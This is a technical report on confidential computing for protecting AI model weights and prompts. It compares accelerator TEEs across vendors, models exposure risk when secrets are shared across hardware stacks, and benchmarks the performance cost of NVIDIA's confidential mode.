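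Maia chips could become more important to Microsoft's customers even if they never rent one directly. According to a TechRadar headline, Microsoft is moving to make in-house silicon its "main AI engine". A company that sends prompts to a model running on Maia would then need to know whether the service still provides the evidence that an NVIDIA-based service could.

Intel is unusual in making both a widely used CPU TEE and accelerators. An Intel accelerator such as Gaudi 3 could join a confidential virtual machine through TDX Connect if it implemented the device's side of TDISP. A buyer would need Intel to confirm that support and provide a way to check the accelerator's firmware. TDX by itself protects only the processor's memory, so running a Gaudi card in a server with TDX would not protect the data in the card's own memory.

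In 2024, Huawei researchers described Ascend-CC, a design for the company's Ascend accelerators that requires no trust in the host. The accelerator receives encrypted data, weights and programs, and isolates its memory from the host's software. It also attests to the task it is running, so a user can check that the intended model processed the data. The researchers tested the design with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and reported little slowdown.

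Ascend-CC would avoid a weakness of every NVIDIA deployment on an Intel or AMD host, where an attacker who breaks the CPU's protection also gets the prompts and keys. But it is a research prototype, and a customer would need Huawei to confirm which commercial chips include the design. Many companies outside China could not use it, because the US government warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could violate American export controls.

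### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the Apple device that sends them. Apple built the original version almost entirely from its own parts, with servers that use Apple chips and an operating system derived from the one on its phones.

Apple records the software image of each production release in a public log that it can add to but cannot change without detection. The user's device checks the servers and encrypts its request only for those that can prove they are running software from this log. Apple also publishes the images, the source code of some security components and a tool that lets researchers run the server software on a Mac.

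Outsiders can therefore examine the same software that handles users' requests, which is more than Google allowed when it launched Private AI Compute. They have less evidence about the hardware. Apple makes the chips and certifies their keys, and researchers cannot use their own Macs to tell whether a server in a data centre has been altered. To reduce this risk, Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, and a third party observes later checks.

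Another company cannot use Apple's system to protect its own model, because the servers run only software that Apple has signed, and Apple neither sells them nor rents them out. The system's tight integration makes it easier to verify but also prevents a second owner from adding its own weights or key server.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute now runs on machines that Google provides as well as on Apple's hardware. Requests on Google's machines depend on the same Intel and NVIDIA protections as other companies' confidential services.

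### Running a model on processors alone

A model owner can avoid using accelerators by running the whole model inside a CPU TEE. This removes the accelerator's firmware and certificates from the hardware stack. The customer can verify the processor with Intel's or AMD's existing attestation, and several clouds rent out suitable machines.

The TEE itself slows inference only modestly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights inside Intel TEEs. Throughput was less than 10 per cent lower and latency less than 20 per cent higher than on the same processors without a TEE. The tests used AMX, a part of recent Intel processors that speeds up matrix multiplication.

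The larger problem is the processor's memory bandwidth. A fifth-generation EPYC has 12 memory channels, each making up to 6.4 billion 8-byte transfers a second, for a maximum of about 614 gigabytes a second. A TPU 8t reads its memory at 6,528 gigabytes a second, more than ten times as fast.

Decoding requires reading the active weights for every token. If a model uses all of its trillion one-byte weights each time, one such processor can produce at most about 0.6 tokens a second. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. With 40 billion active weights, the limit rises to about 15 tokens a second for one user. Real speeds would be lower. Different users' tokens also often need different weights, which makes it harder to share each read among users.

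Inference on CPUs alone is therefore practical for small models, and for large ones when users can wait. It could also suit a small part of a workload that needs the strictest separation from GPU vendors. It cannot replace accelerators for a service with many users, and the CPU's memory is still vulnerable to the TEE.fail attack.

### The options compared

The table lists the alternatives to NVIDIA's accelerators. "Not confirmed" means the feature may exist, but a buyer should not assume it does. Entries dated 2025 or earlier may be out of date.

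| Chip | Host TEE | Who can check the accelerator | Who can buy or rent it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8tx | AMD SEV | The system checks each TPU; customer access to the evidence not confirmed | Google Cloud customers; selected customers in their own data centres | "Coming soon", November 2026 |
| Google Trillium in Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP for the CPU servers; hardened platform for the TPUs | Google's internal service | Nobody outside Google | In service since November 2025 |
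| AWS Trainium | Nitro isolation | AWS signs evidence about software; a report from the chip is not confirmed | AWS customers | Chips available; security as described to 2025 |
| Microsoft Maia | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Mainly Microsoft's own services | Link encryption described in 2024 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | Intel TDX on the host only | Not confirmed | Server buyers | On sale since 2024; confidential mode not confirmed |
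| Huawei Ascend | None required in Ascend-CC | The user, in the research design | Mainly buyers in China | Research prototype, 2024 |
| Apple chips in Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own design | Users' devices; researchers can inspect the software | Nobody outside Apple | In service since 2024 |
| AMD Instinct MI400 series | AMD SEV-SNP with SEV-TIO | AMD lists device attestation; a public verifier is not confirmed | Server buyers and large laboratories | Launched July 2026; Linux support incomplete when last checked |
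| Processor alone | AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX | No accelerator; the customer checks the processor | Cloud customers and server buyers | Available in 2026; too slow for busy services with the largest models |

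## How many independent hardware stacks there are

Four of the nine alternatives compared above use, or can use, AMD's SEV on the host processor. A buyer who counts accelerator brands will therefore overestimate how many of these options fail independently. Comparing the parts each stack depends on gives a more reliable count.

### Stacks as sets of parts

Here, {Intel TDX, NVIDIA} means an NVIDIA GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, and {AMD SEV, TPU} means Google's TPU 8tx. Each name covers the hardware and its firmware, signing keys and verification services. A stack fails if either part fails, because either failure can expose the weights.

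Suppose a model owner uses secret sharing to divide a secret across these two stacks. An attacker then needs one failure in each, and four pairs of failures would be enough:

- Intel TDX and AMD SEV
- Intel TDX and the TPU
- NVIDIA and AMD SEV
- NVIDIA and the TPU.

Reliability engineers call these minimal cut sets, because removing any failure from one of them leaves the secret safe.

If the NVIDIA GPU has an AMD host instead, the stacks become {AMD SEV, NVIDIA} and {AMD SEV, TPU}. The accelerators still come from two vendors, but a failure of AMD SEV alone now exposes the secret. If AMD SEV does not fail, the secret is exposed only when both the NVIDIA and TPU protections fail.

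*RMPocalypse* (2025) describes an attack on AMD's page-ownership table that worked on every AMD processor generation with SEV-SNP, from Zen 3 to Zen 5. Mixing AMD hosts of different generations would therefore not have protected against it.

### The arithmetic with independent parts

The calculations below assume that each part has a 5 per cent chance of failing over some period and that parts fail independently. The 5 per cent is arbitrary, so the results show how the arrangement of parts changes the odds but do not estimate real risk.

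- **One stack** stays secure only if both parts do, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. It fails with probability 9.75 per cent.
- **A secret copied to two disjoint stacks** stays safe only if all four parts hold. The chance of exposure is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent.
- **A secret divided across two disjoint stacks** leaks only if both stacks fail. The chance is 0.0975², or 0.95 per cent.
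- **A secret divided across two stacks that share AMD SEV** leaks if AMD SEV fails, or if AMD SEV holds and both accelerators fail. The chance is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05², or 5.2 per cent.

The same method gives results for other pairs.

| Two stacks | Minimal failure sets when divided | Exposure if copied | Exposure if divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Intel TDX, NVIDIA} and {AMD SEV, TPU} | Any one part from each stack | 18.5% | 0.95% |
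| {AMD SEV, NVIDIA} and {AMD SEV, TPU} | AMD SEV; or NVIDIA and TPU | 14.3% | 5.2% |
| {Intel TDX, NVIDIA} and {AMD SEV, NVIDIA} | NVIDIA; or Intel TDX and AMD SEV | 14.3% | 5.2% |
| {Intel TDX, NVIDIA} and {AMD SEV} | AMD SEV with either other part | 14.3% | 0.49% |
| {Intel TDX} and {AMD SEV} | Intel TDX and AMD SEV | 9.75% | 0.25% |

A part shared between stacks makes a secret less safe if the secret is divided among them, but safer if each stack holds a full copy, because an attacker then has fewer different parts to try. An owner who copies a secret only to add capacity may therefore prefer stacks that share parts, while an owner who divides one should avoid them. The last two rows include stacks with no accelerator, which have fewer parts that can fail but run large models slowly.

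Overlap within a single stack matters less. AMD makes both halves of a Helios rack, so one mistake by AMD might break both, but breaking either half is enough to break the stack. If each half fails 5 per cent of the time, the stack would fail 9.75 per cent of the time if the failures were independent, and 5 per cent if the halves always failed together.

By this count, customers can now rent only one independent accelerator stack with documented confidential computing, because the Intel and AMD versions both use NVIDIA hardware. The TPU 8tx would add a second once it is available. AMD's Helios could replace the TPU as the second stack but would not add a third, because Helios and the TPU both have AMD hosts. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack overlaps with every other NVIDIA stack. Amazon's Trainium could count as another stack for an owner willing to trust Amazon's isolation of its own servers.

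### Failures at different times

The messaging service Signal built a working system on the same reasoning. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes SVR3, which lets users who lose their phones recover an encryption key with a PIN. SVR3 splits each key across Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP in Google's and Nitro in Amazon's. An attacker who breaks two of the three still cannot reconstruct the key.

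The researchers assume that an attacker is unlikely to break all three within the time it takes to learn of a flaw and replace the affected machines. This is reasonable for flaws that vendors can patch quickly. It is less safe for physical attacks on server memory, because Intel and AMD do not plan to protect processors already sold against them.

SVR3's added secrecy also makes recovery less reliable, because all three clusters must be running. A design that could recover the key from any two would still work if one cluster went down, but an attacker would also need only two. With the illustrative failure rate of 9.75 per cent per stack, the chance of exposure would rise from 0.09 to 2.7 per cent. Signal deployed part of SVR3 to millions of users, but it removed a deprecated SVR3 field from its server code in January 2025, so the paper may not describe what the company runs today.

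A patient attacker might steal one share this year and another three years later. Proactive secret sharing counters this by replacing the shares from time to time without changing the secret. In the earlier example, stacks A and B held 9 and 8 as shares of the digit 7. To refresh them, the stacks add 3 to A's share and subtract 3 from B's, keeping only the last digit of each result. A now holds 2 and B holds 5, which still add up to 7. A thief who combined A's old 9 with B's new 5 would get 14, which gives the digit 4 instead of 7.

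The benefit of refreshing shares and repairing broken stacks grows with time. Suppose each of two disjoint stacks has an independent 9.75 per cent chance of failing every year. After five years without a refresh, the chance that both have leaked their shares is 16 per cent. If the owner refreshes the shares and repairs any broken stack every year, the chance is 4.7 per cent.

*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. The system removes machines whose vendors have revoked them, admits replacements and gives the new group fresh shares. A group has 3*t* + 1 machines, and any *t* + 1 shares reveal the secret. The paper assumes that different TEE implementations need different exploits and that an attacker never controls more than *t* machines at once.

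That assumption is hard to satisfy with only a few kinds of TEE. If a group of 3*t* + 1 machines contains three kinds, at least one kind must account for at least *t* + 1 machines, so an exploit for that kind could reveal the secret. The prototype used Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, which is made by the Chinese company Hygon. Chuang and colleagues found that attestation for both Intel designs relies on the same Intel-signed program, so the two are not fully separate. Xu and colleagues count each hardware version as its own implementation, which allows more variety in theory, but *RMPocalypse* affected three AMD generations.

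### Shared standards

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Google products implement many of the same standards, so a mistake in a standard can affect every product that implements it correctly. The arithmetic so far does not account for this, because it assumes the four companies are independent.

IDE, which encrypts traffic on the PCIe link, had three such mistakes. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), an attacker who could craft traffic on the link might make a receiver accept old or incorrect data. AMD and Intel confirmed that the flaws affected them. SecurityWeek reported that the affected products included some of Intel's Xeon 6 processors and possibly AMD's EPYC 9005 series. Those families include supported hosts for NVIDIA GPUs and the host for the TPU 8tx, so even the first pair in the table above overlaps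 here.

The practical danger was small. An attacker needs physical or low-level access to the link, and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* rates the first flaw's severity at 1.8 out of 10. But PCI-SIG warned that the flaws could let an attacker breach the isolation between TEEs on systems that use IDE and TDISP (The Hacker News, 2025).

NVIDIA reported that the flaws did not affect it. CERT/CC gives no reason, but NVIDIA's current GPUs may not depend on IDE, because they encrypt data before it crosses the link and use bounce buffers. This separate method is less convenient for processor makers, but it may have provided some real diversity in this case. By December 2025, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had not said whether the flaws affected them.

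SPDM is shared even more widely, since NVIDIA's GPUs and TDISP devices both rely on it. *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, by Cremers, Dax and Naska, lists AMD, Google, Intel and NVIDIA among the companies behind the organisation that maintains SPDM. A flaw in how SPDM checks identities could therefore let fake devices into several vendors' stacks.

### Shared code and interfaces

Confidential virtual machines also inherit old software interfaces, such as ACPI, which a computer's firmware uses to describe the hardware to the operating system. ACPI tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs. In a cloud, the host supplies these tables.

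In *BadAML*, Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025) used such a program to insert their own code into the kernel of a confidential virtual machine without changing its attestation. They demonstrated the attack on Linux and Windows, and describe it as independent of processor architecture. As a defence, they restricted which memory the programs could reach, and tested this on 18 kinds of cloud virtual machine. Privasys' Linux patch *ACPI* (2026) proposes a similar restriction for virtual machines on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

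A flaw in a shared interface does not always affect every stack that uses it, though. Edgeless Systems' software for confidential containers, Contrast, had this flaw in its AMD versions, including the one with GPUs, but not in its Intel version. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29914* (2026), the Intel version was unaffected because its checks covered the contents of the ACPI tables. Dividing a secret between an AMD version and the Intel version would have kept it safe from this attack.

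Reference code can also spread mistakes between vendors. The Trusted Computing Group publishes sample code for TPM security chips, and a flaw in that code could let an attacker read data stored in a TPM. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* states that AMD believes its own firmware TPMs are affected. Any other company that used the code could have inherited the flaw.

A larger overlap will come from Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, which is a small block inside a chip that measures firmware, gives the chip its identity and signs attestation reports. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open hardware group that hosts the project, lists commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. The group intends companies to adopt the code "as-is, without modification". AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project and jointly decide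 major technical questions, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025).

If these companies put Caliptra into the chips that matter here, a flaw in its signing code could undermine an AMD host, a Google TPU and a Microsoft accelerator at once. Each chip would still have its own secret, so stealing one chip's key would not reveal the others. Each company also integrates Caliptra differently, so some physical weaknesses would remain specific to one vendor.

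### Shared memory, factories and operators

The most serious documented overlap between stacks is in server memory, where the TEE.fail attack works against both Intel and AMD processors. A stack built on Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs shares no named part with one built on AMD SEV and TPUs, but both keep secrets in the kind of memory that TEE.fail targets.

Intel and AMD processors also have similar weaknesses that attackers can exploit without a probe. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes that flaws in speculative execution, in which a processor guesses its next steps to save time, have affected both companies. Another study used memory access patterns to infer what Intel virtual machines were doing. In *TDXRay*, AMD responds that the study reveals no new flaw in its products, because it already excludes such techniques from what SEV-SNP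 promises to stop. Software that leaks information through its memory access pattern on one company's processor might therefore also leak it on the other's.

TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes NVIDIA's GPUs, AMD's server processors and Google's TPUs, while Intel makes the main parts of its recent server processors itself. An earthquake or a blockade could cut off supplies from TSMC, which would reduce capacity but not expose any secrets. To break two stacks through TSMC, an attacker would have to alter two companies' designs during manufacture without either company noticing. This is possible in principle, but much harder than exploiting a known flaw in memory encryption.

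The operator is easier to overlook because its name is not on the chips. The forum essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that processor makers provide isolation and attestation but no proof of who physically controls a machine. Google rents out NVIDIA GPUs on Intel and AMD hosts and plans to offer the TPU 8tx, so a customer could split a secret between two hardware stacks that are both in Google's buildings.

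When an attack already works on both processors, physical access determines the risk. Suppose anyone with access to the memory slots succeeds, and each operator has a 5 per cent chance of attacking its customers or letting in someone who does. The risk with one operator is 5 per cent, however many brands of chip it uses, but the chance that two independent operators both do so is 0.25 per cent. SVR3 used three clouds as well as three kinds of hardware for this reason.

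An honest operator can also compensate for faulty hardware. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) divides trust between the chip manufacturer and everyone who runs the platform. Its privacy claims hold if either can be trusted, so a leak requires both a hardware flaw and someone inside the platform to exploit it. A guarded data centre is therefore a useful second layer of protection, except against attacks that an outsider can carry out remotely.

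Finally, the model owner's systems are part of every stack. If one key server controls which machines can receive shares on both stacks, a thief who takes it over can send all the shares to their own machines. Similarly, SVR3's users have to trust the app that Signal writes.

### How a shared cause sets a floor

A shared weakness lets one event break every stack. If that event has probability *c*, and two stacks would otherwise both fail separately with probability *q*, the probability that a secret divided between them is exposed is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*. This is at least *c*, however small *q* is.

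The table uses the same illustrative 5 per cent per part and assumes that the common cause breaks all the stacks.

| Chance of a common cause | One stack | Divided across two | Divided across three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.75% | 0.95% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9.8% | 1.05% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

If the stacks have no common cause of failure, each additional stack cuts the exposure roughly tenfold. If a common cause has a 1 per cent chance, the second stack cuts the exposure to 1.9 per cent, less than a fifth of its level with one stack, but the third cuts it only to 1.1 per cent. A fourth would bring it to about 1.0 per cent, so the owner would gain more by removing the common cause, for example by using a second operator.

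Not all the overlaps described above count toward *c*. The IDE flaws affected the integrity of a link and required physical or low-level access to it, while *BadAML* let a host run its own code inside the virtual machine. An owner has to decide which attacker to consider, then count only the shared parts that attacker could exploit. Nobody has published the failure data needed to calculate *c* for these stacks.

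### Diversify or harden

Supporters of vendor diversity argue that it limits the damage from one vendor's failure. Xu and colleagues observe that Intel and AMD designs have had different weaknesses. For example, Intel's SGX has been vulnerable to speculative-execution attacks, and AMD's SEV to attacks on memory encryption and integrity. *RMPocalypse* supports the argument for diversity, since it attacked a table specific to AMD. The difference between the Intel and AMD versions of Contrast also supports it. TEE.fail is strong evidence against it, but only for attackers with physical access to the machines.

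Sceptics reply that young, little-studied stacks add weak points. TechRadar argues that the credibility of confidential computing depends on how many years people have spent attacking it. Connell and colleagues acknowledge that every new kind of enclave, or new version of an existing one, takes careful work to check against the threat model. They also found that using several clouds costs more than using one. Money spent on extra clouds is not available for auditing the first stack.

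The companies behind Caliptra have sided with the sceptics on one component, for which they share a single public design. In an Open Compute Project statement, Google's Partha Ranganathan says the aim is to let the community "collectively harden" a block that everyone can trust across different chips. Four companies reviewing one public design may well find more mistakes than each would find in its own private design, but any mistake they all miss would be in all of their chips.

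Much of the disagreement disappears once the owner decides whether to copy or divide the secret. If the established stack has the usual 9.75 per cent chance of failure, and a new one has a 30 per cent chance because few people have examined it, copying the weights to both raises the chance of exposure to 37 per cent. The sceptics are right in this case, and the owner should harden one stack or wait until the second has been studied more.

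With secret sharing, adding the same weak stack lowers the exposure to 2.9 per cent. Even if the second stack were certain to fail, the exposure would stay at 9.75 per cent, because an attacker learns nothing from one share alone. Halving the failure rate of each part in the established stack would lower the exposure to 4.9 per cent, so adding the second stack is the better choice here, provided the two stacks fail for different reasons.

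However, software has to split the secret and coordinate the two stacks, and a flaw in it could expose everything. If this software has more than about a 2 per cent chance of failing, hardening the single stack becomes the better option. The advantage of splitting also applies only to shares that reveal nothing on their own. If the owner puts half of the model's layers on each of two ordinary stacks, the chance of losing at least half of the weights is 18.5 per cent, the same as the exposure from copying.

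When two stacks overlap, the owner should harden the shared part first. Suppose a secret is divided between an AMD SEV host with an NVIDIA GPU and an AMD SEV host with a TPU. Halving the chance of an AMD SEV failure lowers the exposure from 5.2 to 2.7 per cent, while halving the chance of an NVIDIA failure lowers it only to 5.1 per cent. Moving the NVIDIA GPU to an Intel host would lower it to 0.95 per cent without making any part more secure.

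## What confidential mode costs on one vendor's hardware

To judge how much dividing a model between vendors slows it down, an owner first needs to know the model's speed on one vendor's hardware with confidential mode on. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, confidential mode reduces the throughput of well-configured software by about 1 to 3 per cent. It can reduce the throughput of unmodified software by 30 to 40 per cent, mainly because the processor and the GPU spend more time waiting for each other.

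Asad and Grunseid (2026) give the most detailed measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Their company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing and benefits if the performance loss looks small, but their method allows a fair comparison. They used one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel Xeon processors, and ran each workload from the same disks with protection on and off. With protection on, the workload ran in an Intel TDX virtual machine with the GPU's confidential mode enabled. A loss of 10 per cent means the protected system produces 90 tokens in the time the unprotected one produces 100.

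The GPU's arithmetic barely slows down, because data inside its memory is unencrypted. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8 per cent of its ordinary speed. They work for Phala, which sells confidential computing. Slowdowns occur when commands or data enter or leave the GPU.

### The cost of a command and the cost of a link

The processor drives the GPU by sending it commands, which confidential mode encrypts. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program and found that a command took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on. Waiting for the GPU to finish took about 1.6 microseconds either way.

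Twelve microseconds matter because each decode step needs many commands. The authors put the number at about 185 for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on the open-source inference engine vLLM. That gives an expected delay of

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms per step.

In the actual run, with eight requests at once, protection cut throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Each step produces eight tokens, so a step took 4.5 milliseconds (8 ÷ 1,772 seconds) without protection and 6.8 milliseconds with it. The difference of 2.3 milliseconds is close to the prediction.

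This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper does not show how the authors counted the commands in that run. In their simulated model, 181 commands added 3.7 milliseconds, well above the 2.2 milliseconds predicted by the same rule of 12 microseconds per command. With eight GPUs in one confidential group, a command took about 31 microseconds. The authors advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum.

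Confidential mode also slows data exchange between GPUs over encrypted NVLink. Across four B200s, bandwidth fell by 11 to 12 per cent when the GPUs' copy engines moved the data and by 18 per cent when their arithmetic units did. For two standard group exchanges, the reported losses are 10 per cent, but the underlying figures work out at 16 and 13 per cent. Very short messages slowed the most, taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

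Encryption does not explain all of the delay in confidential mode. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds for each exchange between Blackwell GPUs. They found almost the same delay, 9 to 13 microseconds, between Hopper GPUs, whose NVLink traffic is unencrypted. They suspect the cause is set-up work in NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect. Their company, Tinfoil, sells confidential inference.

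In confidential mode, Blackwell also loses multicast, a feature that lets the NVLink switches add up results from several GPUs. The switches are outside the trusted boundary in this mode and cannot read the data, so the GPUs have to do the additions.

A simple formula combines the two costs. Suppose a step normally takes time *T*, sends *n* commands and spends time *t* waiting for NVLink, and that confidential mode cuts the link's bandwidth by a fraction *b*. The protected step then takes roughly

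*T* + *n* × 12 µs + *t* × *b* / (1 − *b*).

In an illustrative 20-millisecond step that includes 4 milliseconds of waiting on the links, a 15 per cent cut in bandwidth adds 0.7 milliseconds. Ten commands add another 0.12 milliseconds, for a total slowdown of about 4 per cent. With 185 commands, the total would be about 15 per cent. The formula leaves out the largest slowdown on a single GPU, which occurs when confidential mode stops the processor and the GPU from working at the same time.

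### Removing the first cost on one GPU

Larger batches spread the delay over more users. The 2.3-millisecond delay in the vLLM test was half as long as an ordinary step with eight requests. Asad and Grunseid project that this share would fall to about 15 per cent at the batch sizes of a commercial service, where each step does more work.

A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU operations so that the processor can start them all with a single command. In the simulated model, confidential mode lengthened a step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds when the processor sent every command separately, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when one graph covered the whole step. Real engines gain less because they often break the graph into pieces. vLLM broke it at every attention layer, so many commands remained.

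**An asynchronous copy thread** addresses the lost overlap. After each step, the engine copies the new token back to the processor, which uses it to schedule later work. Normally the engine requests this copy and keeps preparing the next step while the GPU works. In confidential mode, the copy passes through the bounce buffer, and the request does not return until the copy is complete. The scheduler has to wait, and the GPU then sits idle until the scheduler catches up.

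On an unmodified version of SGLang, another open-source engine, this problem reduced the throughput of the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B by 34 to 39 per cent. Batching did not help, and the loss was largest at the highest load, 64 requests at once. The GPU was busy 57 per cent of the time instead of 74 per cent, so it used less power.

The remedy is to move the copy to a separate thread, which waits in place of the scheduler. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's software changes, which include such a thread, cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. That matched the speed without confidential mode and recovered a throughput loss of about 35 per cent.

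With these changes, Qwen2.5-72B stayed within 0.6 per cent of its ordinary throughput at up to 32 requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2 per cent and the worst 6.5 per cent. The paper attributes the fall in throughput loss from 34–39 per cent to under 1 per cent to the fixes, but the two figures come from different models. A model with 72 billion weights does more work per step than one with 8 billion, so a fixed delay would have reduced its throughput by a smaller percentage even without the fixes.

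Yin and Wang studied the same problem in vLLM but attribute it to a different cause. They ran a 27-billion-parameter model on one B300 with 128 simultaneous requests, and the time per token rose from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. In their profile, small copies from the CPU to the GPU accounted for nearly all of the increase. Each step made six of these copies, and each copy took about 1.36 milliseconds longer than usual, adding 8.1 of the 8.7 extra milliseconds. Even if that run also sent 185 commands per step, at 12 microseconds each they would account for only about a quarter of the delay.

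Rewriting the copies barely helped, but turning off vLLM's overlapped scheduling raised throughput with protection from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. This was 1 per cent below an unprotected run with overlap also turned off, and 9 per cent below the fastest unprotected run, which reached 4,522. The second comparison is more useful to a buyer, since an unprotected service would use the fastest settings.

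Yin and Wang also tried a separate copy thread. At 512 requests, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, compared with 6,020 without protection. The thread therefore closed about half of the gap. The paper says it closed up to 92 per cent, but that figure matches the share of unprotected throughput reached. They measured this in a single test campaign and had to return the hardware before they could repeat it. Both studies support the same fix, though the second found a smaller benefit.

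### Four and eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid used MiniMax-M2.7 for their main multi-GPU test. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 6 billion of its 229 billion weights for each token. They ran it on a version of SGLang that included the fixes and sent it 32 requests at a time, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. With tensor parallelism across eight GPUs, the loss was 2.8 per cent in one set of repeated runs and 3.6 per cent in another. Across four GPUs, it was 1.5 per cent.

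The four GPUs also delivered 94 per cent of the throughput of all eight. If the model fits on four, an operator could run two copies on the same server and serve nearly twice as many requests as with one copy spread over eight.

Short answers cost much more. The authors varied the length of the answer on eight GPUs and kept everything else the same.

| Answer length in tokens | Throughput loss |
|---|---|
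| 256 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 1.1% |

These are single runs, and the authors estimate that such runs vary by about two percentage points. Another run at 2,048 tokens gave 4.8 per cent. But the trend is too large to be noise, and four GPUs showed the same pattern, with a loss of 15 per cent for 256-token answers.

Prefill is the likely reason the average loss falls as answers get longer. If a model represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers, each exchange between GPUs for a 1,024-token prompt involves about 17 megabytes, and the speed of the encrypted link limits it. A decode step for 32 users involves only about half a megabyte per exchange, and the authors argue that the time the GPUs spend reading memory mostly masks the delay from this traffic. A longer answer adds decode steps, which slow down less, while the prefill stays the same.

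One result does not fit this explanation well. Prefill should matter much more with 32,768-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, but a single run with 16 requests showed no measurable loss. Operators with long prompts should therefore test their own workloads before relying on either figure.

### Why tensor parallelism pays more than expert parallelism

Under tensor parallelism, GPUs have to add together some of the results they exchange. If one GPU holds the top half of a matrix, *W₁*, and another holds the bottom half, *W₂*, each multiplies its half by the matching half of the input, *x₁* or *x₂*. The layer's result is the sum, *x₁W₁ + x₂W₂*. This exchange and addition is called an all-reduce, and the amount of data it moves grows with the number of tokens.

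The layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many separate sets of matrices, called experts. In expert parallelism, each GPU stores some of these experts whole, and a token's data travels only to the GPUs that hold the few experts it needs. If each GPU also handles the attention calculation for its own users, attention needs no all-reduce.

Asad and Grunseid compared the two approaches with 32 requests and 256-token answers. One model split its attention calculation between pairs of GPUs, and the other ran it whole on each GPU.

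| Prompt length in tokens | Attention divided: MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs | Attention whole: Qwen3.5-397B, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| About 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| About 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| About 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The losses move in opposite directions as prompts get longer, which supports the explanation. But the models and the number of GPUs also differ, and both runs used expert parallelism for the experts. At the shortest prompt length, the model without divided attention lost more. Sending tokens to experts takes many small messages, which are subject to the fourfold delay on short transfers.

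Verma and Drean isolated the effect of tensor parallelism better by running one model, Kimi K2.6, on four and on eight B300s. With a single request on unmodified vLLM, the model in confidential mode kept 59 per cent of its ordinary throughput on four GPUs and 46 per cent on eight. At 128 requests, it kept 73 and 68 per cent. A wider split involves more GPUs in every exchange, and the penalty is worst when there is little other work to hide it.

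Training also depends heavily on these exchanges. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps on eight GPUs took 11 to 13 per cent longer in confidential mode in two configurations. Steps took 24 per cent longer in a third configuration, which used 8-bit arithmetic, because the faster arithmetic made communication a larger share of each step. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18 to 32 per cent with different training software.

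### Why other studies report different losses

NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs with Intel TDX and a version of SGLang that included the fixes. It advertises 98 per cent of ordinary performance, but the loss was 2 per cent or less in only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length in its table, and the average loss was 3.9 per cent. NVIDIA also ran the unprotected test without an option that speeds up exchanges between GPUs, so the loss against the fastest possible baseline may be larger.

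Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla found much higher losses in July 2026, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They rented a single H100 from Google Cloud and reported throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, dividing each gap by the protected throughput. Dividing by the unprotected throughput, as Asad and Grunseid do, gives losses of 15.0 and 17.5 per cent.

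The table lists the results on a common basis, and all of them come from systems using Intel TDX. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the largest losses, for a small Llama model on an H200.

| Study | GPU | Engine | Model | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang, unmodified | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang with fixes | Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% at up to 32 requests |
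| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | SGLang with fixes | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% or about 3% at the main test point |
| NVIDIA | B300s | SGLang with fixes | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | vLLM, default settings | Four models of 26 to 35 billion weights | 13–28% |
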